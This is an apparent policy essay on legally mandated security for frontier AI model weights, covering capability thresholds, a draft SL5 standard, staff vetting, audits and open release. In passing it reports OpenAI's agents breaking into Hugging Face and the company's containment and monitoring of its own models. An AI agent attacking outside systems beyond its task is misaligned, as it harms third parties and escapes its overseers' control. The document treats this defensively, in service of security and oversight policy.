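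### The cost of a false alarm

A forecast can be wrong, and an unnecessary facility is expensive. In an invented example, the facility costs $500 million, and a developer that needs it but hasn't built it loses $2 billion because it has to delay its model. If *p* is the probability that the developer will need the facility, building now is worthwhile when *p* × $2 billion is more than (1 − *p*) × $500 million, which is true for any probability above 20 percent. If the developer will certainly need the facility eventually and is only deciding whether to finish it a year early, a false alarm costs a year's interest on the money. At 10 percent interest, that is $50 million, and the break-even probability falls to about 2 percent.

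These calculations leave out some drawbacks. Researchers work more slowly if they can reach the weights only from a closed room, and a large fixed expense is harder for a new company to bear than for Google. After two or three false alarms, developers would also press the regulator to ignore the forecasts.

OpenAI's handling of Astra provides some evidence of the burden a cautious trigger imposes, because the company acted before it had confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, many other tasks still on hold, and monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The comparison with weight security is loose, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and much of the burden came from containing its own models.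 But a company that could manage these measures could probably manage to tighten access to its weights for a few weeks on a suspicion that proved wrong.

Forecasts should therefore trigger the slow steps that disrupt research least, such as designing and constructing a facility. The developer would have to move its weights and staff there only when tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. If the forecast put the crossing too early, the building would stand empty for a while, but research would continue as before.

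### Disputed thresholds and avoided tests

Critics can point out that even the companies that set capability thresholds struggle to define them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity vague. It objects that the threshold requires a model to automate attacks, although a model could give human hackers enormous help without automating them.

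The developer also does most of the measuring of a model's capabilities. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A shared measure would make companies easier to compare, but nobody seems to have a good one. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

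These are serious problems, but a law without thresholds has them too. A court applying a reasonableness standard would also have to judge how dangerous the model was, probably only after a theft. A regulator could at least define the thresholds in advance, have outside testers check the results, and correct a definition that didn't work.

A company may also avoid tests if a bad result would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Without cheating, it can test less often, use easier problems or put less effort into getting the best performance from its model. The law can reverse this incentive by presuming that a model has crossed the threshold unless the developer shows that it hasn't. A company that skipped the test would then have to pay for the stronger security anyway. OpenAI applied much the same principle to Astra when it acted because it "cannot rule out" the Critical level.

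The presumption works only if someone outside the company judges the evidence. Otherwise a developer could rule out a danger with a weak test. The presumption would also need an exception for plainly harmless models, or every small company would have to pay for biology tests.

### A flat minimum

Requiring the same security for every frontier model would be simpler. Inspectors would not have to argue about biology or hacking tests, and developers could build to one standard from the start. A flat minimum would also protect models with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

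This is a strong argument for the lower levels. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, and Google recommends SL2+ for all its misuse thresholds. If most leading models have already crossed the first threshold or are close to it, there is little benefit in making each developer prove that its model is dangerous before the law requires the developer to restrict access to the weights. The law could instead require something near SL3 from every company that trains a frontier model.

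A flat minimum works less well above SL3. If the legislature set it at SL4, some developers would have to pay for protection against states before their models were valuable enough for a state to try to steal. With a minimum of SL3, a developer could comply fully while protecting a model that automates AI research only with defences designed to stop criminals. A flat SL3 minimum, with one or two capability thresholds that trigger stricter requirements, would avoid most of the testing disputes over less capable models and still require stronger security for the most dangerous ones.

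## Could a legal baseline stop a state's intelligence service?

A law that requires stronger security for the most dangerous models will eventually have to require protection against states, which makes sense only if developers can provide it. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and its SL4 benchmark included confidential computing only "when available". RAND warned that sufficient security could take much more investment than developers seemed likely to make, and that developers had to start immediately.

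RAND's study covered only what developers could do on their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies may eventually need support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. It proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the rules become stricter and more specific as models improve.

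RAND has since become more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such a facility could reach SL5 today with proven technologies. The design relies on data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. Because the software stays fixed and few people or networks can connect to it, RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. They would not protect a model during training. Nobody has yet tested the claim at full scale, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

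### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn SL5 into requirements for training and research as well. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The group's technical members include security engineers from frontier developers and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft, numbered 0.1.

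The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies use. An overlay adjusts the catalogue for a particular purpose. This one adjusts 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security, and leaves most of the ordinary controls to later versions. It starts with facilities, hardware and staff because these take longest. For example, a chip maker must settle security features before it finalises a chip's design, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for the next generation.

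Under the draft, a developer keeps its most capable models in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks inside a larger network that is cut off from the outside world. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave.

The control on exfiltration, SC-7(10), requires hardware that physically limits how much data can leave an enclave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft doesn't set a figure, but suppose a regulator wanted any theft of a trillion-weight model over the network to take at least five years. The last column assumes four bytes of text per token.

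| What the thief takes | Size | Highest permissible limit | Text that fits within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, two bytes per weight | 2 terabytes | 12.7 kilobytes a second | 3,200 tokens a second |
| Everything, half a byte per weight | 500 gigabytes | 3.2 kilobytes a second | 800 tokens a second |
| A quarter, half a byte per weight | 125 gigabytes | 0.8 kilobytes a second | 200 tokens a second |

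A research team could perhaps work within 800 tokens a second, but a popular public service could not. The draft suggests saving capacity by sending only the model's results, without its intermediate reasoning. The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

Control AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. The draft suggests enforcing this cryptographically, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. An engineer who wanted to sell the weights would have to recruit or trick a colleague.

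PE-2(3) applies a similar rule to the building. Only people at the highest of five staff sensitivity levels may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This makes it harder to plant a device or walk out with a disk, neither of which a limit on network traffic would prevent.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether chips that meet the requirements will be available in time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Their draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but they ask whether such a certificate means much. A law could require an outside inspector.

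### How far developers have to go

In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), one of the task force's leaders estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 measures and that others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish such information. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which concluded that neither existing data centres nor the developers could prevent a state from stealing weights. Neither source is an audit, and developers may have improved since, but both suggest that a law requiring SL5 immediately would put every developer in breach.

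Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government help close the gap. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, says it would take two to three years. The White House would coordinate agencies including the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). These agencies would fund research into secure hardware and software, help companies screen staff, and share intelligence about attacks.

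The buildings are the most expensive part. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

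The proposal aims to make SL5 available, but Nevo leaves open whether the government should later require companies to adopt the new protections, pay them to do so, or let them decide. A statute could therefore require the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model to move its weights to a suitable facility once the programme made one available.

### Can rules keep up with attackers?

Official standards are developing slowly. NIST planned to publish a draft of its first overlay for AI systems early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had only an annotated outline, which assumed a moderate level of existing security (NIST, 2026). The overlays are also voluntary. Work on data centres is somewhat further along. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, identifies security gaps and makes basic recommendations.

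Attackers' tools are changing faster. Thiergart said in her talk that somebody had recently used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core (kernel) of the Linux operating system, which she called a relatively high bar for a model. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also exploited a previously unknown flaw. These incidents show that a model can do work that used to take a skilled specialist, but neither shows that a model can break into an isolated network.

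AI agents probably help weaker attackers most. A criminal gang of ten whose agents did the work of another ninety people would match the workforce of an OC4 operation. It would still lack a state's spies, legal cover and ability to intercept communications, but security that would have stopped the gang in 2024 might not stop it now.

The next table compares several legal processes with an attacker's tools, assuming that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles either every four months or every year.

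| Process | Time | Growth at four months per doubling | Growth at a year per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between checks on "very large" developers under the FRONTIER Act | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Interval between reviews of that act's minimum requirements | 1 year | 8 times | 2 times |
| HIPAA reform, from proposal to expected final rule | 2.5 years | 180 times | 5.7 times |
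| CMMC, from statute to contracts | 6 years | 260,000 times | 64 times |

No trend is likely to last long enough to produce the largest figure, and a model that can do a task eight times as long doesn't succeed in eight times as many break-ins. Defenders can use the same tools, though Nevo expects them to adopt new ones more slowly than attackers because they must test and approve each one first. Even so, a rule that depends on the details of current attacks could be badly out of date before it takes effect.

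### Which controls age well

A rule goes out of date quickly if it names a software version, an encryption method or a tool for detecting attacks. The SL5 draft requires developers to screen outside data for hidden instructions and poisoned examples, but says that the best available defences cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. A legislature would therefore probably regret requiring one of today's detection tools by statute.

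Limits on copies and access last much longer. Limiting access also leaves a foreign service fewer people to bribe or threaten. In this invented example, the service approaches everyone with access and has an independent 2 percent chance of recruiting each person.

| People with access | Chance of theft if one recruit is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
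| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

A two-person rule helps only modestly if a hundred people have access, because the intelligence service will probably be able to recruit two of them. It works much better when few people have access. Recruits might not be able to coordinate, and the service could hack an account instead, but neither complication weakens the case for keeping the group small.

Some durable controls contain figures that need updating. A network limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second, for example, becomes too loose if thieves can compress stolen weights further. The law could instead require that stealing the weights over the network take at least five years, and have a regulator recalculate the limit for each model. Similarly, the EU code defines the criminals that developers must stop partly by a budget of up to €1 million. As AI makes attacks cheaper, that budget buys a stronger attack, so developers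 must strengthen their defenses even if the code isn't amended.

Buildings change so slowly that the pace of legislation hardly matters. A shielded room will still be useful in ten years, and a developer will be more willing to pay for one if the requirement is stable.

### Whether any company can hold out

Perhaps no private company can withstand a state that makes stealing its weights a top priority. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which RAND lists as having invested heavily in security. An isolated network still needs software, data and spare parts from outside, and each delivery gives a spy an opportunity. Companies may also weaken inconvenient measures, for example by keeping a few "strictly limited" connections to a network they were told to isolate and calling the result equivalent.

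A law can be worthwhile without stopping every theft, so this objection is convincing only against a law that promises to stop them all. Suppose foreign services make three serious attempts on a developer in a year, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. If better security cut the chance for each attempt to 5 percent, the yearly chance would fall to 14 percent. Over five years at the same rate of attempts, the chance of at least one theft would reach 54 percent, but by then newer models would probably have made the stolen one much less valuable.

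Better security also reduces the number of attackers who could succeed. Even the most capable states can mount very few OC5 operations. If nothing less would work, most states could not attempt the theft, and the others would have to give up another important target to do so. They would also be more likely to get caught, since an attacker who must recruit two insiders or send data out slowly for months has more chances to make a mistake.

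In practice, it is hard to decide what a developer should be liable for. A penalty for every successful theft would punish companies even for thefts they could not have prevented, which the law could avoid by instead penalizing the failure to implement a required control.

### The cost to research

Under strict isolation, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because the SL5 draft requires a developer to test and sign all code first. Thiergart warned that the extreme separation of information typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre.

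The draft reduces these burdens by keeping a system inside the enclaves only if it needs the weights. Researchers can test new code elsewhere on the isolated network, which they can reach from secure rooms in a city office. Engineers who study how a model works internally would still need the enclave, so they would bear more of the burden.

Training one model across several sites is harder. Each enclave must stay in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. A courier who carried 2 terabytes a day would move an average of 23 megabytes a second, far more than the network limit allows, but the data would arrive in one daily batch. Computers that train a model together normally exchange updates much more often. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction might make multi-site training infeasible, and ask for ideas.

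For most models, these restrictions would not be worth the lost time, so a law should apply them only to models that could automate AI research or do comparable harm if stolen.

### Vetting people

A foreign service can bypass many technical controls by recruiting someone who already has access. Governments deal with this partly through security clearances, but Thiergart considers the US process too slow for AI companies. Many of the companies' technical staff are also not US citizens, and some of them would be hard to replace.

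A rule that excluded foreigners would be costly and would miss spies who are citizens. It would also conflict with employment law. US employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, and may not choose staff by citizenship unless another law or a government contract requires it. A company that excluded foreign researchers on its own initiative could therefore face lawsuits.

The SL5 draft assigns vetting by position instead. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and people in the two most sensitive levels also have interviews and verified references. Those at the highest level repeat the screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. But a company can use only information that private employers may lawfully obtain. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring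 privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit.

Nevo suggests that Congress may need to create exceptions to employment law and points to nuclear regulation as a precedent. A narrow exception would be easier to defend if only twenty people at each company needed intensive vetting. Colleagues of any nationality could keep working with the model through approved software.

### Training methods and imitation

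Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival might catch up in other ways, such as by stealing the methods used to build models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could build an equivalent model with an eighth of the computing power, though it would still need data, chips and skilled staff.

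The researchers identify 44 ways to steal training methods, which are harder to guard than weights. The experts they consulted rated the attacks that exploit people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Their main recommendation is to divide information so that few people know a complete method. At the upper levels, this could mean restricting travel, remote work and conversations between colleagues. Requiring all of this by law would probably harm research more than rules about weights, which concern a few large files.

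Rivals can also use distillation, which weight security doesn't prevent. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, some claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it on ChatGPT. But outsiders cannot collect answers from a model that its developer uses only internally. Weight security therefore matters most for these internal models, and strict isolation is also most practical for them.

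Protecting weights would remain useful even if foreign developers caught up without stealing anything. Thiergart argues that states would then have stronger reasons to sabotage each other's models, since a delay of a few months could decide who benefits first from automated research. Two-person approval and isolated networks help against both sabotage and theft, while a limit on outgoing data helps only against theft.

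### What the government would owe in return

A legal duty to resist foreign states would be fairer if the company's own government had duties too. An intelligence agency is better able than a company to check whether a job applicant works for a foreign service, and the company may never hear about a planned attack. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key staff, regular intelligence reports, and quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA try to break in using methods that private testers cannot replicate.

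Securing the supply chain also requires government help. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Commerce Department map where data centres' components come from and discourage companies from buying them from China. A single developer could inspect its own equipment but could not create a trusted supplier for a part that only Chinese factories make.

The statute could require developers to restrict copies and access now, and to prepare for isolation before they train a model that requires it. It could also require the government to provide vetting, warnings and realistic tests by the date the stricter duties begin. If the government missed that date, developers would get more time, except for measures they could carry out alone. Thiergart suggests offering companies cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for reaching a given level. Cheaper electricity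 would be a reasonable incentive, but exemptions from fire or safety rules could create new dangers.

Dependence on the government could also give officials leverage over developers. If a developer needed official vetting and a government-owned data centre to operate legally, officials could threaten to withhold them in a dispute like the one that led to Anthropic's blacklisting. Congress could reduce that risk by entitling every covered developer to the support on published terms and letting developers appeal to a court if an agency refused it.

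## What do developers do today, and how could a regulator check it?

A government needs to know what protections developers already have before it can require stronger ones or help developers build them. Most of the public evidence comes from the developers' own documents, and outsiders can confirm little of it.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains a few of the more than 100 security controls the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Employees who need access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access soon expires. Company devices run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need an extra review.

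Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure RAND's experts disagreed about. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time to make copying a model undetected very difficult, so they were apparently not yet that low in May 2025. It gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some people or systems were probably still exempt.

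Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets at once. It excludes attacks by about ten groups with resources similar to a state's, and by states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic justifies these exclusions on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model would not make the excluded attackers much more dangerous.

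The standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term Anthropic applies to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover the engineer in the earlier example, who sells files she is allowed to open, even if she has no special skill. Two-person approval would still hinder her, but Anthropic did not claim that its ASL-3 security would stop her.

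Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The EU code, which Anthropic has since signed, has no such exclusion, so the company's promise under the code is broader than its ASL-3 standard.

Outsiders have verified some of this. Anthropic holds several security certificates that required audits, and outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls. The company reports that these auditors made "important suggestions for improving the design", but it doesn't name the auditors or describe their findings. It also reports that 5.2 percent of its employees work on security or related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. An auditor could easily check that figure, but it is a weak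 indicator of how hard the weights are to steal.

### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, mainly to contain its own models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It redesigned its research network so that an intruder cannot reach the internet by taking over only one task or supporting service. It also reduced the number of permanent permissions and began to improve how it collects and monitors security logs.

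These changes would probably obstruct a thief too, since anyone who broke into a research server would need to get past a second barrier before sending the weights out. But OpenAI mentions the weights only once in three posts about these safeguards between 7 August and 1 September, when it promises "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". A regulator would want to know who can decrypt the weights and where the company keeps the keys.

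Google DeepMind's framework specifies which attackers to defend against but not which security measures to use, while OpenAI's specifies measures but not attackers. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which commits it to giving the AI Office a full account of its security, but Meta has made no such commitment.

An outsider who rates companies on their public statements mostly measures how much the companies publish. A developer with excellent security could score worse than one with weak security and a longer policy.

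### Publishing enough without helping a thief

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. Suppose a developer publishes that its alarm goes off when a server sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief who stays just below that limit can copy a 2-terabyte model in a little over 40 days. If the developer writes only that it monitors outgoing traffic, that doesn't help the thief, but it also doesn't let anyone else judge how good the monitoring is.

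Some details are much more useful to a regulator than to a thief, so a law could treat them differently.

| Detail | Value to a regulator | Value to a thief | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the protection should stop | High | Low | The public |
| How many people can read the weights | High | Low | The public |
| Minimum time to copy the weights over the network | High | Low | The public |
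| How the company calculated that time | High | Moderate | The regulator |
| Alarm settings and systems exempt from controls | High | High | An inspector on the premises |
| Names of people with access and locations of copies | High, for spot checks | High | An inspector on the premises |

California uses redacted publication, which requires few resources but lets the developer decide what to remove. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness. The developer's explanation of a redaction helps only if someone can compare it with the full text.

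Confidential filing solves that problem by giving the regulator the full text, as the EU code does for the AI Office. But a regulator that collects every developer's security plans becomes an attractive target. It also gets only the developer's description, which could include controls that are missing from half the developer's servers.

An independent auditor can inspect the servers. The most sensitive details can stay on the premises, because the regulator needs only the auditor's conclusions and enough evidence to trust them. The weakness is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The three methods work best together, because the public can see the developer's goals, the regulator can see the reasoning behind them, and an inspector can check details such as alarm settings.

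None of this justifies keeping the rules themselves secret. A thief gains very little from knowing, for example, that the law requires two people to approve every transfer. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other signatories of a letter to President Trump objected to a confidential federal framework for reviewing frontier models. That framework concerns the models' abilities more than the storage of their weights, but the objection applies to both.

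### What certificates leave out

Anthropic lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, both common among software companies. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a proper process for identifying its security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them.

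Both schemes involve an outsider examining real evidence, which a published policy does not. But the company largely decides which systems the assessment covers, so it might include the service that customers use and leave out the research servers that hold the newest model. Neither scheme sets a minimum for protecting weights. A developer could probably obtain both even if hundreds of employees could read the weight files and nothing limited outgoing data.

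OpenAI has acknowledged the need for audit and compliance programmes designed for AI. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* listed them among six security measures that would require further research and investment.

### What an auditor can test

An auditor can hire people to try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the developer has a proven weakness to fix, but what a failure shows depends on how hard they tried. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. That is about an eighth of the effort of ten criminals working for four months (about 170 person-weeks), which is roughly an OC3 attack. It is less than half a percent of the effort in a state's standard OC4 operation, in which 100 people work for a year (5,200 person-weeks).

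Testers can make up some of the difference by starting with inside access. The auditor can give them an employee's laptop and password, on the assumption that a real attacker would eventually get both, and see whether they can reach the weights. This is also a sensible way to test what an insider could do.

Access logs are easier to check thoroughly. Suppose employees opened the weights 5,000 times in a year, and each session required a second person's approval. The table shows the chance that an auditor who checks randomly chosen sessions finds at least one without approval.

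| Sessions without approval | Auditor checks 25 | Auditor checks 100 | Auditor checks all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 40% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 100% |

If staff often skip approval, a small sample of log entries will show it, but the sample will almost certainly miss a single theft. Since the logs are electronic, the auditor can write a program to check every entry. That check will still miss the theft if the thief deleted the entry or used a copy that the logging system doesn't cover. The auditor should therefore find out whether the people who can open the weights can also edit the logs.

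A register of copies lists only the copies the company knows about, so an auditor should search the servers for files large enough to be weights and compare the results with the register. A more demanding test is to put a dummy file of the right size on an unapproved server and time how long the security team takes to notice it. Neither method will find copies on disks that are stored offline.

For personnel checks, the auditor can compare the list of accounts that have access to the weights with the company's vetting records. If there are 40 accounts and 37 vetted people, the company has to explain the other three accounts. The auditor may also be able to tell from the records whether people who left the company lost their access the same day, but not whether one of the 37 works for a foreign government.

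### Passing one audit and failing another

All these tests can show whether a developer does what it promised and whether that is enough. A developer can keep its promises and still have weak security.

A company's framework might promise that a second person will approve every session in which someone opens the weights, that each session will end within eight hours, and that the company will log every session. If an auditor checks 5,000 sessions and finds that the company kept these promises every time, the company passes a compliance audit.

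But the servers can send out 100 megabytes a second. An engineer with one approved session could copy the whole 2-terabyte model in about five and a half hours, without the knowledge of the colleague who approved the session in good faith. The framework doesn't mention outgoing data, so the compliance auditor would find no violation. An auditor asked whether the protection was adequate should fail the company. If the developer cut the limit to 1 megabyte a second, one session would yield at most 29 gigabytes, less than 1.5 percent of the model.

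Illinois will require the first kind of audit. The FRONTIER Act would require both, but the second only for "very large" developers. An audit of adequacy is harder to write into law, because an auditor can judge adequacy only against a particular attacker. If the law doesn't specify one, two competent auditors may disagree, like the experts the judges imagined in *LabMD*. If the auditor must accept the developer's list of attackers, the developer can pass by excluding the difficult ones. An auditor working from Anthropic's ASL-3 list, for instance, would have no reason to ask about an engineer with approved access.

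### An alleged breach

Even an audit of compliance can depend on how the auditor interprets the developer's policy. At least one critic has accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy, because employees of the companies that own its data centres might be able to steal the weights from the machines. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, and some cloud companies develop rival models, so an auditor may have to decide whether their employees count as such teams.

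Anthropic could reply that someone who works on the machines that process its weights is a sophisticated insider and therefore excluded. The critic considers this an extreme stretch of the word "insider", since these people don't work for Anthropic. The policy also treats other companies' systems as a separate category. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, which suggests that it did not ignore the risk. Only an inspection could show whether those controls would stop a determined cloud company.

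On the text alone, the critic seems to have the better argument about the word, but that doesn't show that the weights were poorly protected. If a developer used similar wording in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to win the same argument before proving a violation. A developer could avoid the dispute by stating explicitly whether its security is meant to stop attackers who work for cloud companies.

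### Who may audit

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. The agency will consider whether these organisations have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. A developer may pay its assessor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an organisation, which is sensible because the organisation's files may describe a developer's weaknesses.

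The law doesn't require expertise in protecting weights specifically. A team that is good at testing whether a model helps with biology may know little about encryption keys, so it would be better for the agency to designate organisations for particular kinds of work. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary, but developers have one legal reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the agency's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

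An earlier version of the bill distinguished between the two kinds of audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a new commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with the law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted text drops that division and defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 sets no minimum for weight security, such an audit would mostly check whether a developer had kept its own promises.

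The second law creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid financial ties that could affect their judgement, and the state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The weaker rule gives auditors who hope for a job offer soon after the audit a reason to be lenient. This is a particular problem in this field because few people can judge a frontier developer's security, and the developers want to hire them.

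At the federal level, the main commitment to outside audits is a voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to have an internal team check their controls, an independent auditor or evaluator assess them, and a board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

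According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditor will assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, the audit is closer to a check of compliance than of adequacy. The controls also concern how models behave, including whether they hack into other systems. A company could ask its auditor to examine how it protects its weights too, but it could keep its promise under the accord without letting the auditor find out who can copy them.

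## Does a duty to guard weights limit a developer's freedom to publish them?

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which leaves the developer little to protect from theft. A security law that ignored this practice could in effect ban it. The main American and European texts avoid this by ending all or most of the duty to guard weights once the developer publishes them, though some of these texts restrict publication through separate rules.

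### Where the security duty ends

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois cover "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act covers "nonpublic" ones. SB 1047's security clause would have covered copies "controlled by the developer". The EU code states most clearly when the duty ends. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted" (Samwald et al.).

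These words leave the decision to publish with the company. An engineer who posts the files without the company's permission because she believes AI should be open has made an unauthorised transfer, which the state laws require a developer's framework to address. If the company decides to post the same files, it hasn't breached any duty to secure them.

SB 1047 would have differed slightly, because it could have required a developer to protect the files it offered for download. A developer still controls its own copies after publication, and SB 1047's clause covered unsafe modification as well as theft. Guarding those copies against theft would be pointless, but if an attacker altered the official copy, thousands of people might download the tampered model. The specific duties in the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the EU code end at publication, when tampering could affect the most people.

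### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. That July, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

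LLaMA was far too small for any of these texts to cover. The table shows whether a frontier developer that shared a model in the same way today would still have to guard the weights at each stage.

| Stage | SB 1047 | State laws ("unreleased") | FRONTIER Act ("nonpublic") | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer has the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved researchers have copies too | Yes, but not the researchers' copies | Probably | Yes | Yes |
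| Somebody posts the weights online | Yes, its own copies | Probably | Probably not | Apparently not |
| The developer publishes the weights | Its own copies, mainly against tampering | No | No | No |

The texts differ most after a leak. "Unreleased" seems to refer to the developer's decision, so the duty formally continues even if anyone can find the files. "Nonpublic" describes the weights themselves, and the EU code doesn't specify who must make them available, so under those two texts the developer's duty can end if a thief publishes the stolen weights.

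Whether a leak frees a developer from guarding the leaked weights makes little practical difference. It would matter if the developer argued that the leak also freed it from guarding related weights, such as those of a later version or an internal version that never refuses a request. A regulator should treat each of these as a separate set of weights, because a thief who has the leaked model would still gain something by stealing the others.

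### Separate rules on release

SB 1047 included a rule on release that was unrelated to theft. Section 22603(c) of the California Legislature's final text barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same test applied to most uses of the model inside the company.

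The reference to derivatives would have affected open releases most, because a company that publishes a model's weights can't stop others from retraining it, as a company that only sells access can. The publishing company would have had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It therefore could not have relied on the model's refusals if a user could easily train them away.

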